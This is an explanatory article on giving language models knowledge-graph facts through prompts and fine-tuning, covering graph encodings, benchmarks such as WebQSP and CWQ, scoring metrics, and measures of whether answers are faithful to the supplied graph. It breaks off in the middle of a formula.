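# Graph prompting and instruction tuning: getting open language models to use structured knowledge reliably

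## Knowledge graphs, prompts and two kinds of access to a model

A knowledge graph stores facts as named relations (links) between entities (nodes), such as people, places, films and diseases. Graph prompting gives a language model part of such a graph along with a question, so that the model can answer from the supplied facts as well as from what it learned in training. Instruction tuning is further training on examples that pair an instruction and its input with the desired response. Applied to graphs, it trains a model to use the facts in its prompt. Researchers mostly do this with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, inspect and train further. Vendors offer many commercial models through a black-box API, which lets customers send inputs and receive outputs but not access the parameters.

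Language models and knowledge graphs can make up for each other's weaknesses. Language models hold knowledge implicitly in their parameters, where nobody can easily check it, and they sometimes produce fluent falsehoods. *Unifying Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs* (Pan, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that credits Einstein with discovering gravity in 1687. A graph holds each fact explicitly, and an editor can correct one without retraining anything. But graphs are hard to build and never complete, so the model's fluency and general knowledge are still needed. Pairing the two also assumes that the model bases its answer on the graph, which is difficult to establish because a model that already holds the answer in its weights can produce it while ignoring every fact in the prompt.

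### Triples, hops and answer paths

One fact in a knowledge graph is a triple, written (subject, relation, object). If E is the set of entities and R the set of relations, a knowledge graph is a set of triples drawn from E × R × E, that is, from all the possible combinations of an entity, a relation and another entity. Here is a very small one:

- (Titanic, director, James Cameron)
- (James Cameron, born in, Ontario)
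- (Ontario, located in, Canada)
- (James Cameron, birth year, 1954)

Strictly, 1954 is a value, not an entity, and many graphs store values and entities differently. Here it can count as a node.

Answering the question "In which country was the director of Titanic born?" takes three triples. The director relation leads from Titanic to James Cameron, the born-in relation leads from him to Ontario, and the located-in relation leads from Ontario to Canada. Each step along a relation is a hop, so this is a three-hop question, and the chain of three triples is its answer path. The fourth triple is true and adjacent to the path, but irrelevant to the question. In a real graph, most of the triples around an entity are irrelevant in the same way.

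Real graphs are also very large. Wikidata, which volunteers edit, and Freebase, which Google ran until 2016, cover general knowledge. Others cover a single field, as UMLS does for medicine. The largest graph that Pan and colleagues list held about 488 million entities and 1.7 billion relations, too many to fit in any prompt. Google's Gemini 4 models accept about a million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). If a triple takes ten tokens, a full prompt holds about 100,000 triples, less than 0.01 per cent of that graph. A person or a program therefore has to choose a subgraph, the part of the graph that the model receives for one question.

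### From question to answer

Systems that answer questions over a graph generally work through five steps.

1. Link the entity. Software matches words in the question to a node. "Titanic" is the name of a ship and of several films. The word "director" rules out the ship, but the software still has to settle on the film from 1997.
2. Retrieve a subgraph. Starting from the linked node, a retriever collects nearby triples. If every node had twenty outgoing links, the third hop alone would bring in 8,000 of them, so retrievers rank and discard.
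3. Encode the subgraph. A graph has no first node and no last one, whereas a model reads a sequence. An encoder turns the triples into sentences, into chains of linked facts or into learned vectors.
4. Prompt the model. The prompt combines the encoded subgraph, the question and usually an instruction, such as to answer only from the facts given.
5. Read the answer. A program extracts an entity name from the output and compares it with the expected one, which means treating "Canada" and "He was born in Canada" as the same answer.

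Some systems repeat the middle steps, letting the model choose at each hop which relation to follow next.

A mistake at any step can make the final answer wrong, but the answer can also be right despite a mistake. Suppose the retriever drops (Ontario, located in, Canada). The subgraph no longer supports an answer, yet almost any current language model will output "Canada" because it has Ontario's location in its weights. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can answer with no facts supplied. An evaluation that scores only the final answer will count the whole pipeline as successful, even though the retriever failed.

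### The black-box case as a formula

Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi (2023), in *Talk Like a Graph*, put the API setting into a compact form. An ordinary prompt is A = f(Q): the model f receives a question Q and returns an answer A. Adding a graph G gives A = f(G, Q). But a text-only model cannot receive a graph as such, so something has to convert it first:

A = f(g(G), q(Q))

Here the graph encoding function g turns the graph into text, and the question rephrasing function q turns the question into a possibly better-worded one. The model f is fixed, takes text as input and returns text. In the running example, G is the four triples and A should be "Canada". The function g might write each triple as a short sentence, and q might leave the question unchanged or restate it as an instruction to find a country. For large knowledge graphs, G is the retrieved subgraph rather than the whole graph,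 so G depends on Q.

With f fixed, the developer can improve only the input. Fatemi and colleagues write this as a search for the g and q that maximise the expected score of the model's answers, averaged over a dataset of graphs, questions and correct solutions:

max over g, q of E[ score_f(g(G), q(Q), S) ]

where S is the correct solution. The space of possible texts is far too large to search exhaustively, so in practice people try wordings that seem promising.

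Even the wording of q can matter a good deal. One of their experiments kept the same description of who is friends with whom and changed only the question. PaLM 2 XXS, a small Google model, answered 42.8% of cases correctly when the question was about an edge between two nodes, and 60.8% when it was about whether two people were friends. But with worked examples in the prompt, the same change reduced the accuracy of the larger PaLM 62B from 46.6% to 38.6%. These are old models tested on artificial graphs, so the numbers should not be applied to a current model reading Wikidata. The results show that input wording alone can shift accuracy by many points in either direction, which makes it harder to compare two models using one prompt.

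### What open weights add

Someone who holds the weights can change f as well. Four operations matter here.

The most obvious method that requires access to a model's weights is training. The developer shows the model many encoded subgraphs with questions and good responses, and adjusts the parameters to make those responses more likely. Some variants use fewer computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. The usual choice is LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the model's layers. Fatemi and colleagues exclude all such methods because they need the model's weights or gradients.

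Open weights also let researchers read the probability of every possible next token. A language model generates text by repeatedly assigning a probability to each token in its vocabulary and picking one. Researchers can compare, for example, the probability of "Canada" with and without the three triples in the prompt. Some APIs return probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens, which is enough for a rough comparison.

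A third possibility is to give the model the graph without converting it to text. A model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. A developer who has the weights can insert other vectors alongside these, including a graph token, which is a learned vector that stands for a node or a whole subgraph. *Graph2text or Graph2token* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the field into methods that supply text and methods that supply vectors. It describes text as interpretable, since a person can read what the model received, and vectors as a finer-grained blend of structure and meaning. With graph tokens, the output of g in the formula is vectors, which an API that accepts only text cannot take.

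Finally, in constrained decoding, a program sets the probability of every token that would break a rule to zero at each step of generation, and the model chooses among the rest. The rule can be that the output must match the graph. If the graph lists Ontario as James Cameron's birthplace, only tokens that spell "Ontario" are available after "James Cameron, born in".

### What vendors sell through an API in late 2026

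The division between open and closed models was clearer in 2023 than it is now, because vendors have since started offering some of this list through their APIs.

Constrained decoding is the clearest case. With OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a developer supplies a JSON Schema, a formal description of the fields and values an output may contain, and models from GPT-4o onward follow it. Google's *Structured outputs* does the same for Gemini. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* explains that the API compiles the schema into a grammar and restricts generation to what the grammar allows. The feature is generally available for models including Claude Opus 5.5. Because a schema can contain a closed list of permitted strings, a developer could list each triple of a small subgraph as a string and require the model to cite only from that list. The model could not then cite a triple outside the subgraph,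 except when it refuses, its output is cut off, or its capitalization differs from the list. Without any training, it would score almost perfectly on whether the triples it cites come from the subgraph.

This still allows less than open weights do. Anthropic rules out recursive schemas, limits the number of fields that may take alternative types to 16, and abandons any schema that takes more than 180 seconds to compile. Listing separate triples is easy, but requiring each triple to start where the previous one ended is harder, because the developer has to spell out the permitted combinations in advance, and their number grows quickly with the size of the subgraph. With open weights, a program can consult the graph at every token instead. The grammar also doesn't cover the thinking the model generates before its final response, so a valid list of citations can follow reasoning that didn't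 use them.

Managed fine-tuning, in which the vendor trains a private copy of its model on the customer's data, is less consistently available. OpenAI is phasing out its self-serve version. Organisations that had never used it lost access on May 7, 2026, and the remaining active customers will be unable to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. The main GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and their fine-tuned versions will shut down eight days later, which will make published experiments that rely on those fine-tuned versions hard to repeat.

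Google is still adding models that customers can fine-tune. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* show that supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on November 20, 2026, but the entries for three Gemini 4 models launched that month don't mention tuning. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's own Nova models, several of Meta's open-weight Llama models and one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024. In April, Microsoft (2026) was offering reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains a model on scores given to its responses, for OpenAI's o4-mini. Customers can therefore train some closed models, but generally not the strongest ones, and only while the vendor keeps the service running.

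The line between open-weight and API access also blurs because developers can train an open model without handling its weights. In February, AWS (2026) announced that Amazon had extended reinforcement fine-tuning to open-weight models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen. An "API model" in an experiment may be tuned or untuned, and constrained or unconstrained. If a tuned open model beats an untuned closed one, its tuning rather than its openness may explain the result.

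### Benchmarks and scores

Papers in this area often use three sets of test questions. WebQSP contains about 4,700 questions that people typed into a search engine, answerable from Freebase in one or two hops. Complex WebQuestions (CWQ) extends WebQSP questions into about 35,000 harder ones that take up to four hops. LC-QuAD 2.0 has about 30,000 questions over Wikidata and DBpedia, a graph extracted from Wikipedia. Its makers generated the questions from templates and paid crowd workers to reword them. Freebase closed in 2016, so WebQSP and CWQ use a frozen copy of it, and the ordinary text used to train language models since then probably contains many of the same facts.

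Researchers usually report two scores. Hit is 1 for a question if at least one correct answer appears in the model's output, and 0 otherwise. A stricter variant, Hits@1, counts only the model's first answer, and papers do not always keep the two names apart. F1 takes account of the whole set of answers. It combines precision, the share of the model's answers that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct answers that the model gave:

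F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the question is "Which films did James Cameron direct?" and the graph lists Titanic, Avatar, Aliens and The Abyss. A model answers Titanic, Avatar and Jaws. Two of its three answers are correct, so precision is 2/3. It found two of the four films, so recall is 1/2. F1 is then 4/7, or about 0.57, while Hit is 1. A model that listed twenty films and got only one right would also have a Hit of 1, but its F1 would be about 0.08. Both scores are averaged over all the questions in the benchmark, and a large gap between them often means that a model is producing long lists or finding only some of the answers.

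The three-hop question about Titanic has one correct answer, and a model that outputs only "Canada" scores 1 on both Hit and F1. Both measures compare the output with an answer key and ignore the subgraph, so the score is the same whether the model followed the three triples in its prompt or recalled the director's biography from its training data.

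## What counts as faithful use of a graph

Researchers can't tell from a correct answer alone whether a model read it from the graph or recalled it from training, so they have devised other tests. They tend to call all of these tests of "faithfulness", although they measure different things. A model can give a correct answer, write a reasoning path that exists in the graph, cite only facts it received, or change its answer when those facts change. It can do any one of these without the other three.

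### Four definitions

Let K be the whole knowledge graph and G the subgraph in the prompt.

An answer is correct if it matches the answer key, which is what Hit and F1 measure.

A reasoning path is grounded if every step in it is a triple in K, the definition used in *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2024) also requires the path to start at an entity in the question and end at the answer. This excludes paths that are grounded but don't help answer the question, such as Titanic → James Cameron → 1954 for a question about countries.

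Evidence faithfulness is the share of the triples a model cites that were in its prompt. If C is the set of cited triples,

evidence faithfulness = |C ∩ G| / |C|

Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, scores evidence faithfulness separately from the answer. Suppose the retriever drops (Ontario, located in, Canada) and the model cites all three triples of the answer path anyway. The path is grounded, since K contains every step, but evidence faithfulness is 2/3, because the model has presented a fact from memory as one it received. The measure is easy to satisfy, since a model that cites only a single irrelevant triple from the prompt scores 1.

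Testing context dependence takes two prompts, one with the original graph G and one with an edited graph G′ whose facts support a different answer. The model should give the new answer when prompted with G′. In the running example, replacing (James Cameron, born in, Ontario) with (James Cameron, born in, Queensland) and adding (Queensland, located in, Australia) makes Australia the supported answer. Editing an irrelevant triple, such as the birth year, should not change the model's answer.

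Each response below has one of the properties and lacks the other three.

| Response to the Titanic question | Correct answer | Grounded path | Cited triples in prompt | Answer follows the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canada" with either subgraph; the path runs through Toronto, and the only citation is (James Cameron, born in, Toronto) | Yes | No | No | No |
| "Ontario" whatever the prompt contains; the prompt held only the birth year, and the model wrote and cited Titanic → James Cameron → Ontario from memory | No | Yes | No | No |
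| "United States" with either subgraph; the path runs through California, and the only citation is the birth-year triple | No | No | Yes | No |
| "Australia" with the edited subgraph, "Canada" with the original; in the edited case the path runs through Brisbane, and the only citation is (James Cameron, born in, Brisbane) | No | No | No | Yes |

These examples are contrived, but the properties also vary separately in real experiments. When Canedo asked models for their evidence before their answer, evidence faithfulness rose by 0.028 and answer F1 fell by 0.021. Training a model to label its sources does not make the labels reliable. *KG-TRACES* (2025) describes a model trained to tag each claim in its reasoning as coming from the graph or inferred. The supplied paths supported 1,414 (81.0%) of the 1,745 claims it tagged as coming from the graph.

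### Correct answers with invented paths

Luo and colleagues built a system that uses constrained decoding to keep a model's paths inside the graph, and they also tested it without the constraint. When asked "Where is JaMarcus Russell from?", the unconstrained model wrote a path giving the former quarterback's place of birth as Tampa, then correctly answered "Mobile, Alabama". Someone who checked only the answer would miss the false birthplace in the explanation, which would mislead anyone who relied on it.

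*Cognition on Graph* (2026) gives a more complicated example, a question about the nationality of the club that Werder Bremen's current coach used to play for. The expected answer is "German". One method named Florian Kohfeldt as the coach and wrongly listed VfL Wolfsburg, which he only coached, as a club he had played for. Wolfsburg is German, so the answer was scored as correct. The paper's own system also answered "German", but it used a newer coach, Daniel Thioune, and a club he had in fact played for. The reference path uses a third coach, Alexander Nouri, who had the job when the question was written. A checker that required the reference path would have rejected the only sound response.

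The same paper reports how common this is, based on a manual check of answers that had been scored as correct. One method it checked, self-consistency, samples several chains of reasoning from the model alone and takes the majority answer. Of its answers scored as correct, 21.8% were right by coincidence, with the central facts of the reasoning wrong. Another 7.3% were wrong but had been scored as correct because the expected string appeared somewhere in the model's reasoning. The percentages are all multiples of 1/55, which suggests a sample of about 55 answers per method, so they are rough.

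Nguyen and colleagues automated the check and ran it on 3,234 multi-hop questions, 1,421 from CWQ and 1,813 from GrailQA, another Freebase benchmark. Their prompts contained worked examples but no subgraph, so the models reasoned from memory and the graph was used only to grade their output. A program matched each written step to the most similar Freebase triple. The match score combined sentence similarity with how closely the entity names agreed, and a step that scored below 0.7 counted as a factual error. The program then checked whether each step began where the last one ended and whether the chain reached a correct answer.

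Reasoning scores averaged 15.76 points below answer scores on CWQ and 16.44 points below on GrailQA. ChatGPT scored 49.85 for answers and 37.13 for reasoning on CWQ. On GrailQA it scored 23.69 and 4.17, which means few of its correct answers came with a path the program would accept.

Some of this gap comes from the checker. When two human experts marked 100 of ChatGPT's CWQ responses, the checker had recognised only 83.88% of the sound chains. It also counts a true step as an error if Freebase lacks it. These problems could account for several points of the CWQ gap, but hardly for all of the difference on GrailQA. Nguyen and colleagues also conclude that the gap widens as models get larger. Their GrailQA figures fit that, but ChatGPT, the largest model by their estimate, had the second-smallest gap of the six on CWQ.

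### The faithful reasoning ratio

Luo and colleagues summarise path quality in one number:

faithful reasoning ratio = correct answers with a grounded path / correct answers

The ratio is calculated only over correct answers. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and writes a grounded path for 60 of those. Its ratio is 75%. Another model answers only 20 correctly, all with grounded paths, and its ratio is 100%, even if it invented a path for each of the 80 questions it got wrong. A user without the answer key sees all 100 responses and cannot tell which ones the ratio covers. The ratio excludes one of the paper's own examples, in which the unconstrained model was asked who Niall Ferguson's wife is, wrote a false family tree and named the wrong woman.

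Ratios are also hard to compare across systems, because two systems rarely answer the same questions correctly. The ratio is still useful alongside Hit, since removing the constraint lowered it to 48.1% on CWQ but barely changed Hit. With the constraint, every path is in the graph by design, so a ratio of 100% shows that the software works but little about the model.

*Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) proposes a measure that covers every question. Its Knowledge-Grounded Rate scores a response 1 if a query on the graph produced the final answer, 0.5 if the graph supplied candidates and the model chose among them from memory, and 0 if the model answered from memory alone. Multiplying the average score by F1 gives Faithful-F1. Without a graph, GPT-4.1-mini had an F1 of 47.7 on WebQSP and a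 Faithful-F1 of zero.

Because Faithful-F1 multiplies two averages, it can be above zero even when no answer is both grounded and correct. If a system uses the graph for half the questions and gets them all wrong, then answers the other half correctly from memory, its Knowledge-Grounded Rate and F1 are both 0.5, so its Faithful-F1 is 0.25. Multiplying the two scores for each question before averaging would give the correct result of zero.

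### Whether the path produced the answer

A model usually writes its path before its answer, but the path may not have led to the answer, because each new token depends on everything before it, including the question and the subgraph. If a model's weights link JaMarcus Russell strongly enough to Mobile, the question alone is enough to produce that answer. The Tampa response is good evidence of this, since an answer that depended on the written path would have been Tampa. With the constraint on, the model wrote "Mobile" in both the path and the answer, but the path may have had no more influence than before. Citations, too, may have no influence on the answers they accompany.

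The way to find out is to alter the path and see what happens to the answer. *LIFT* (2025) defines the influence of step i as

log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r⁽ⁱ⁾)

where a is the answer, q the question, r the written reasoning, and r⁽ⁱ⁾ the same reasoning with step i changed. If the probability of "Canada" is 0.90 after the original path and 0.88 after one that puts Cameron's birth in Queensland, the influence of that step is about 0.02, and the model was scarcely using it. If the probability drops to 0.09, the influence is 2.3. Running the test requires token probabilities and a way to insert altered reasoning, so it is easiest with open weights.

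*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) reports a large test of this kind on 12 open-weight models, using tasks in which the intermediate work determines the result. In one, a model marks a chemistry answer by filling in a true-or-false rubric, and the grade is the sum of the points. The researchers flipped entries in the rubric and asked for the grade again. They counted how often a model's result matched its own intermediate work, and how often it matched both before and after the edit. The second figure was around 18 to 23 percentage points lower on three of the four datasets. The drop was largest on the fourth, where models trace a short program line by line and then predict its output. Qwen3-235B's prediction matched its own trace 74% of the time, but matched both the original and the edited trace only 16% of the time. The model could work out the output directly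 from the program, so it had little need for the trace.

None of these tasks involves a knowledge graph, but a model can take the same kind of shortcut when the answer to a question is already in its weights. Some of the drop reflects difficulty with the final calculation, and most of it disappeared when an external tool computed the result from the models' intermediate work. The equivalent for a graph would be to run the model's path as a database query and return whatever entity it reaches.

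### When the graph is wrong

The edited subgraph lists Queensland as Cameron's birthplace, so answering "Australia" is faithful to the graph but wrong, while the correct answer, "Canada", is unfaithful. Which answer a user would prefer depends on where the graph came from. If the graph lists the drugs a hospital stocks, it is the authority, and anything the model learned in training is probably out of date. If it is a public graph that anyone can edit, most people would want "Canada" and to be told about the error.

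Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, call the second preference situated faithfulness: a model should rely on its context only when that is warranted. They test each question twice, once with a correct passage and once with an incorrect one, and average the two accuracies:

situated faithfulness = (accuracy with true context + accuracy with false context) / 2

A false passage cannot help a model answer a question it could not answer before, so a model that gets 60% of questions right unaided can get at most 60% right with false context. The test uses equal numbers of true and false passages, which limits that model's overall score to 80%. The model would score at most 50% by always following its context, and 60% by always ignoring it. These scores are a poor guide to how a model should use a well-kept graph. If only 5% of the supplied facts were wrong, always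 following them would give up to 95% accuracy.

Huang and colleagues found that both open and proprietary models followed incorrect passages too readily. Warning GPT-4o that the passage might be wrong and letting it weigh the passage against its own knowledge raised its score by up to 24.2 points over just adding the passage to the prompt. *Task Matters* (2025), by contrast, found that models did worse when a task required them to follow a passage that contradicted their own knowledge, with GPT-5.2 losing about 31 points. The two results are compatible because *Task Matters* also found that models rely more on memory as a passage becomes less plausible. A model can therefore accept a believable falsehood and still resist an instruction to work from an absurd one.

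*Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) observes that methods for correcting this tend to push too far in one direction. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) aims for answers that follow the retrieved text, but it criticises earlier methods for achieving this by suppressing the model's confidence in its own knowledge. A model treated that way would answer "Australia" without comment. The most useful response to the edited subgraph would be that the supplied facts give Australia, but that Cameron was in fact born in Canada. A benchmark that expects one entity name can't credit that response. An experimenter who edits facts to measure context dependence therefore has to tell the model to answer from the supplied facts, because without that instruction "Canada" is a sensible reply.

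### When the graph lacks the answer

A fifth demand is that a model indicate when the facts it received do not contain the answer. If (Ontario, located in, Canada) were missing, a model could report that the facts give only Ontario as Cameron's birthplace. It could add that Ontario is in Canada, provided it marked this as coming from its training. A test of this demand has to count both the times a model answers as though the graph supported the answer when it didn't, and the times it declines to answer when the graph did support one.

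The usual scores don't distinguish refusals from wrong answers, since F1 is 0 for both. Canedo gave models the subgraph for a different question and found that they did not flag it as wrong. When the prompt also told them to use only the supplied facts, F1 was close to zero. Canedo interprets this as models declining to answer, but wrong answers would produce the same score. Nguyen and colleagues count abstentions separately, but as failures that lower a model's recall.

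Forcing a model to stay inside the graph does not solve the problem either. If the graph is incomplete, constrained decoding "fails silently" (*TRIAGE*, 2026). The system returns a wrong answer or none, with no sign of whether the graph or the model is at fault. *MissDiag* (2026), a study of question answering with facts removed, cautions that a lower score on an incomplete graph can reflect the missing evidence, the system's reaction to it or the scoring rules. Removing facts close to the answer hurt results most consistently, while removing context around the starting entity sometimes improved them.

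### When the answer key is wrong

Even answer correctness, the simplest of these properties, can be measured only as reliably as the answer key allows. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked more than 1,000 question-and-answer pairs from 16 datasets by hand, with two annotators reviewing each pair. They judged 52% of 100 WebQSP examples correct, along with 49.33% of 300 from CWQ and 38.34% of 60 from the two versions of LC-QuAD combined. These samples are small, and the true rate for WebQSP could plausibly lie between 42% and 62%. The pairs judged incorrect also seem to include badly posed questions as well as bad answers. Even so, the results are dismal for WebQSP and CWQ, the two benchmarks this field mostly relies on.

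Some labels make no sense. The labelled answer to "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" is 2005. Some questions have no definite answer, such as what to do in Atlanta today with kids. Other labels were once correct. For "Who is the president of Peru now?" the answer key gives Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. A model that reads the old Freebase copy and answers "Humala" scores 1, while one that recalls a later president scores 0, so the outdated key happens to reward following the supplied facts. Because the system and the key draw on the same frozen graph, they can share its errors. This helps explain how systems can reach a Hit above 90% on WebQSP, as Luo and colleagues report, when about half the labels may be faulty.

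Label errors also distort the analysis of failures. The manual check in *Cognition on Graph* included answers scored as wrong. Flawed questions or labels caused 26.7% of these failures, and outdated labels caused 6.7%. In another 37.8%, the system reasoned correctly but worded its answer differently from the answer key. Fewer than a third were the system's own mistakes.

*CBench* (2021) had already warned that automatically generated benchmarks contained errors and that all of them go stale as graphs change. Benchmarks for translating questions into database queries have errors too. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports them in 52.8% of one set of 498 examples and 62.8% of another set of 121. More accurate answer keys are possible. Zhang and colleagues built a new Wikidata benchmark in which a database query has to reproduce every answer,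 and found 289 of 300 sampled items correct. But most published comparisons still use WebQSP and CWQ, where a lead of two or three points could easily come from errors in the labels.

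## Writing a graph as text

Changing only how a graph is written in the prompt can shift a model's accuracy by far more than two or three points. Researchers have mostly measured this on small random graphs, where a program computes the correct answers, so the answer keys are reliable.

### Names, edges, order and syntax

A text encoding, the function g in A = f(g(G), q(Q)), specifies how to name the nodes, how to write the edges, what order to put them in and what syntax to use. *Lost in Serialization* (Herbst, Karbevska et al., 2025) divides encodings in much the same way, but treats the arrangement and order of edges as one factor because together they determine how much a model has to search.

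Names can be integers, ordinary words or database identifiers. Wikidata identifies the relation "award received" as P166, and a model that sees only the number has to know what it means. When Canedo compared seven formats on one-hop questions, the five with readable relation names scored within 0.021 F1 of each other. The range widened to 0.234 when the two formats that gave only P-numbers were included. Swapping one readable name for another seems to matter much less. When Markowitz, Galiya and colleagues (2025) replaced the names of historical countries with invented ones in *KG-LLM-Bench*, overall accuracy changed by 0.2 points.

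An edge list writes each edge separately, while an incident list gives each node once, followed by its neighbours. A matrix has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 wherever an edge joins two of them. *Detecting Differences Is Not Understanding Structure* (2026) shows a ring of four nodes as an edge list of four pairs and as a matrix of sixteen zeros and ones. A matrix for 1,000 nodes would have a million entries, however few edges there were, and it has no place for relation names, so it is of little use for knowledge graphs. Computer scientists usually call an incident list an adjacency list, but Fatemi and colleagues use "adjacency" for an edge list of integer pairs.

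### The running example in five encodings

Here are the four triples about Titanic in five encodings. The lengths count spaces but not line breaks.

Edge list, 129 characters:

```
(Titanic, director, James Cameron)
(James Cameron, born in, Ontario)
(Ontario, located in, Canada)
(James Cameron, birth year, 1954)
```

Incident list, 104 characters:

```
Titanic: director James Cameron
James Cameron: born in Ontario; birth year 1954
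Ontario: located in Canada
```

Plain sentences, 135 characters:

```
The director of Titanic is James Cameron.
James Cameron was born in Ontario.
Ontario is located in Canada.
James Cameron was born in 1954.
```

JSON, 138 characters:

```
{"Titanic": {"director": "James Cameron"},
"James Cameron": {"born in": "Ontario", "birth year": 1954},
"Ontario": {"located in": "Canada"}}
```

Python code for the graph library NetworkX, 243 characters:

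```
G = nx.DiGraph()
G.add_edge("Titanic", "James Cameron", relation="director")
G.add_edge("James Cameron", "Ontario", relation="born in")
G.add_edge("Ontario", "Canada", relation="located in")
G.add_edge("James Cameron", 1954, relation="birth year")
```

The incident list is the shortest because "James Cameron" appears in it once as a subject instead of twice. The difference in length grows with the number of facts about each entity. This version lists each triple only under its subject, whereas Fatemi and colleagues' incident encoding, for undirected graphs, lists each edge under both nodes it joins.

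The differences are larger in practice. For subgraphs of 200 triples, Markowitz and colleagues counted an average of 2,645 tokens as an edge list, 4,505 as JSON, 8,171 as Turtle and 13,503 as JSON-LD. Turtle and JSON-LD are web standards for graph data, and both can identify things by web address, which takes many tokens. At those rates, a million-token prompt would hold about 75,000 triples as an edge list but about 15,000 as JSON-LD.

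The same format can vary widely in length, though, depending in large part on how the software abbreviates identifiers. JSON-LD took about 68 tokens per triple in that benchmark and about 33 in Canedo's. *LLM-assisted Knowledge Graph Engineering* (2023) measured one database schema at 5,339 tokens in Turtle and 47,229 in JSON-LD, a ratio of nearly nine, while Markowitz and colleagues' figures give a ratio of less than two.

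No single format is best for accuracy either. Markowitz and colleagues tested seven models on five tasks, and the average scores ranged from 0.34 for JSON-LD to 0.42 for JSON. But JSON-LD was the best format for Amazon's Nova Pro, and Turtle, the second worst on average, was the best for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Nine encodings of the same small graphs

Early tests of language models on graphs tended to use a plain edge list. Liu and Wu (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Graphs*, generated 50 random graphs of 20 to 50 nodes and gave each model the numbered nodes and edges. With no worked examples, GPT-4 found a valid path between two nodes 72% of the time but correctly counted a node's neighbours only 42% of the time. The figures for GPT-3.5-turbo were 50% and 22%. A model can answer with any valid path, but its neighbour count will be wrong if it misses one of the node's edges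 in a list of up to 500.

Fatemi and colleagues made the encoding itself the subject of the experiment. Their main test used random graphs of 5 to 20 nodes and six tasks: checking whether an edge exists, counting a node's neighbours, counting nodes, counting edges, listing a node's neighbours and checking for a cycle. They combined different node names (integers, letters, common first names, politicians, television characters) with different ways of writing an edge, such as a pair in brackets, an arrow or "James and Robert are friends". This gave nine encodings. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent, for the 2022 model PaLM 62B, with no examples in the prompt:

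| Encoding | List neighbours | Count neighbours | Edge exists? | Cycle exists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacency: integers, one pair per edge | 19.8 | 12.4 | 45.8 | 71.6 |
| Incident: integers, neighbours grouped by node | 53.8 | 25.0 | 39.6 | 68.8 |
| Friendship: first names, one sentence per edge | 4.0 | 11.2 | 46.6 | 82.0 |
| Always giving the more common answer | – | – | 54.0 | 82.0 |

The adjacency and incident encodings both use integers to name nodes, so the 34-point gap in listing neighbours comes from how they arrange the edges. In the paper's sample graph, node 2 has six neighbours. The adjacency encoding spreads them across six of the eleven pairs, with the 2 sometimes first and sometimes second, while the incident encoding puts all six in one line. Even with the incident encoding, where the model only had to find and copy a line, it failed almost half the time.

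The incident encoding, however, scored lowest of the nine encodings on both yes-or-no tasks. The scores on those two tasks mean little, because a program that always answered "no" to the edge question and "yes" to the cycle question would have matched or beaten every encoding in the table.

According to the paper's summary, choosing the right encoding brings gains of 4.8% to 61.8%. These figures are the percentage-point gaps between the best and worst of the nine encodings, and few developers would have started with the worst. The 61.8-point gap comes from counting neighbours with worked examples in the prompt. On that task, the two encodings that name nodes with integers scored 66.8% and 75.2%, while the other seven scored between 13% and 18%. Most of the gap therefore reflects node names, not the arrangement of edges. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that integers help when the answer is a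 number.

Grouping also helped larger models more. When asked to list a node's neighbours, the smallest PaLM 2 model did worse with the incident encoding than with adjacency (11.2% against 17.6%), the next largest did slightly better (31.0% against 25.8%), and the one after that did far better (72.2% against 32.8%). *Graph Property Inference in Small Language Models* (2026) found that grouping neighbours by node reduced errors for Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-4-mini, but that Llama-3.2-3B gained less and in one setting did slightly better with an edge list.

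None of the nine encodings helped with listing the nodes that a given node is *not* connected to, and accuracy was 0.5% at best. The encodings include only the edges that exist, so the model has to work out the missing ones by elimination.

### Why closeness in the text helps

To list a node's neighbours from a shuffled edge list, a model has to check every pair and keep track of the matches. If the neighbours are listed together, it only has to read one stretch of text. Herbst and colleagues tested this on six open-weight models by shuffling the edges. Accuracy fell more with edge lists than with lists grouped by node, where a node's neighbours stay together even after shuffling.

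Grouping helps only if it suits the question. In the Titanic example, James Cameron is the object of the director relation. If the subgraph also held his films Avatar and Aliens, an incident list grouped by subject would give each film its own line, and those lines could be far apart. To list the films together, a developer would have to add the reverse relation, for example "James Cameron: directed Titanic, Avatar, Aliens".

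Some tasks also require comparing facts from two places in the prompt. *Lost-in-Distance* (Firooz, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and two Llama 3 models on counting the neighbours that two nodes share. The researchers generated random graphs of 1,000 nodes with about 100 neighbours each, then put only the two nodes' edges in the prompt, one node after the other. They moved the shared neighbours to the beginning, middle or end of each node's list, which changed the distance between each shared neighbour's two mentions without changing the graph.

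Models were already known to use information in the middle of a long prompt less well than information at either end, and the experiment reproduced that effect. When the first group of shared neighbours was at the start of an adjacency-encoded prompt, moving the second group from the end to the middle cut accuracy from 40% to 20%. But the best arrangement put both groups next to each other in the middle. Moving the second group from there to the end reduced accuracy by up to 50%.

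To separate the two effects, the researchers wrote accuracy on the joint task as

accuracy(p₁, p₂) = γ × A(p₁) × A(p₂) × H(d)

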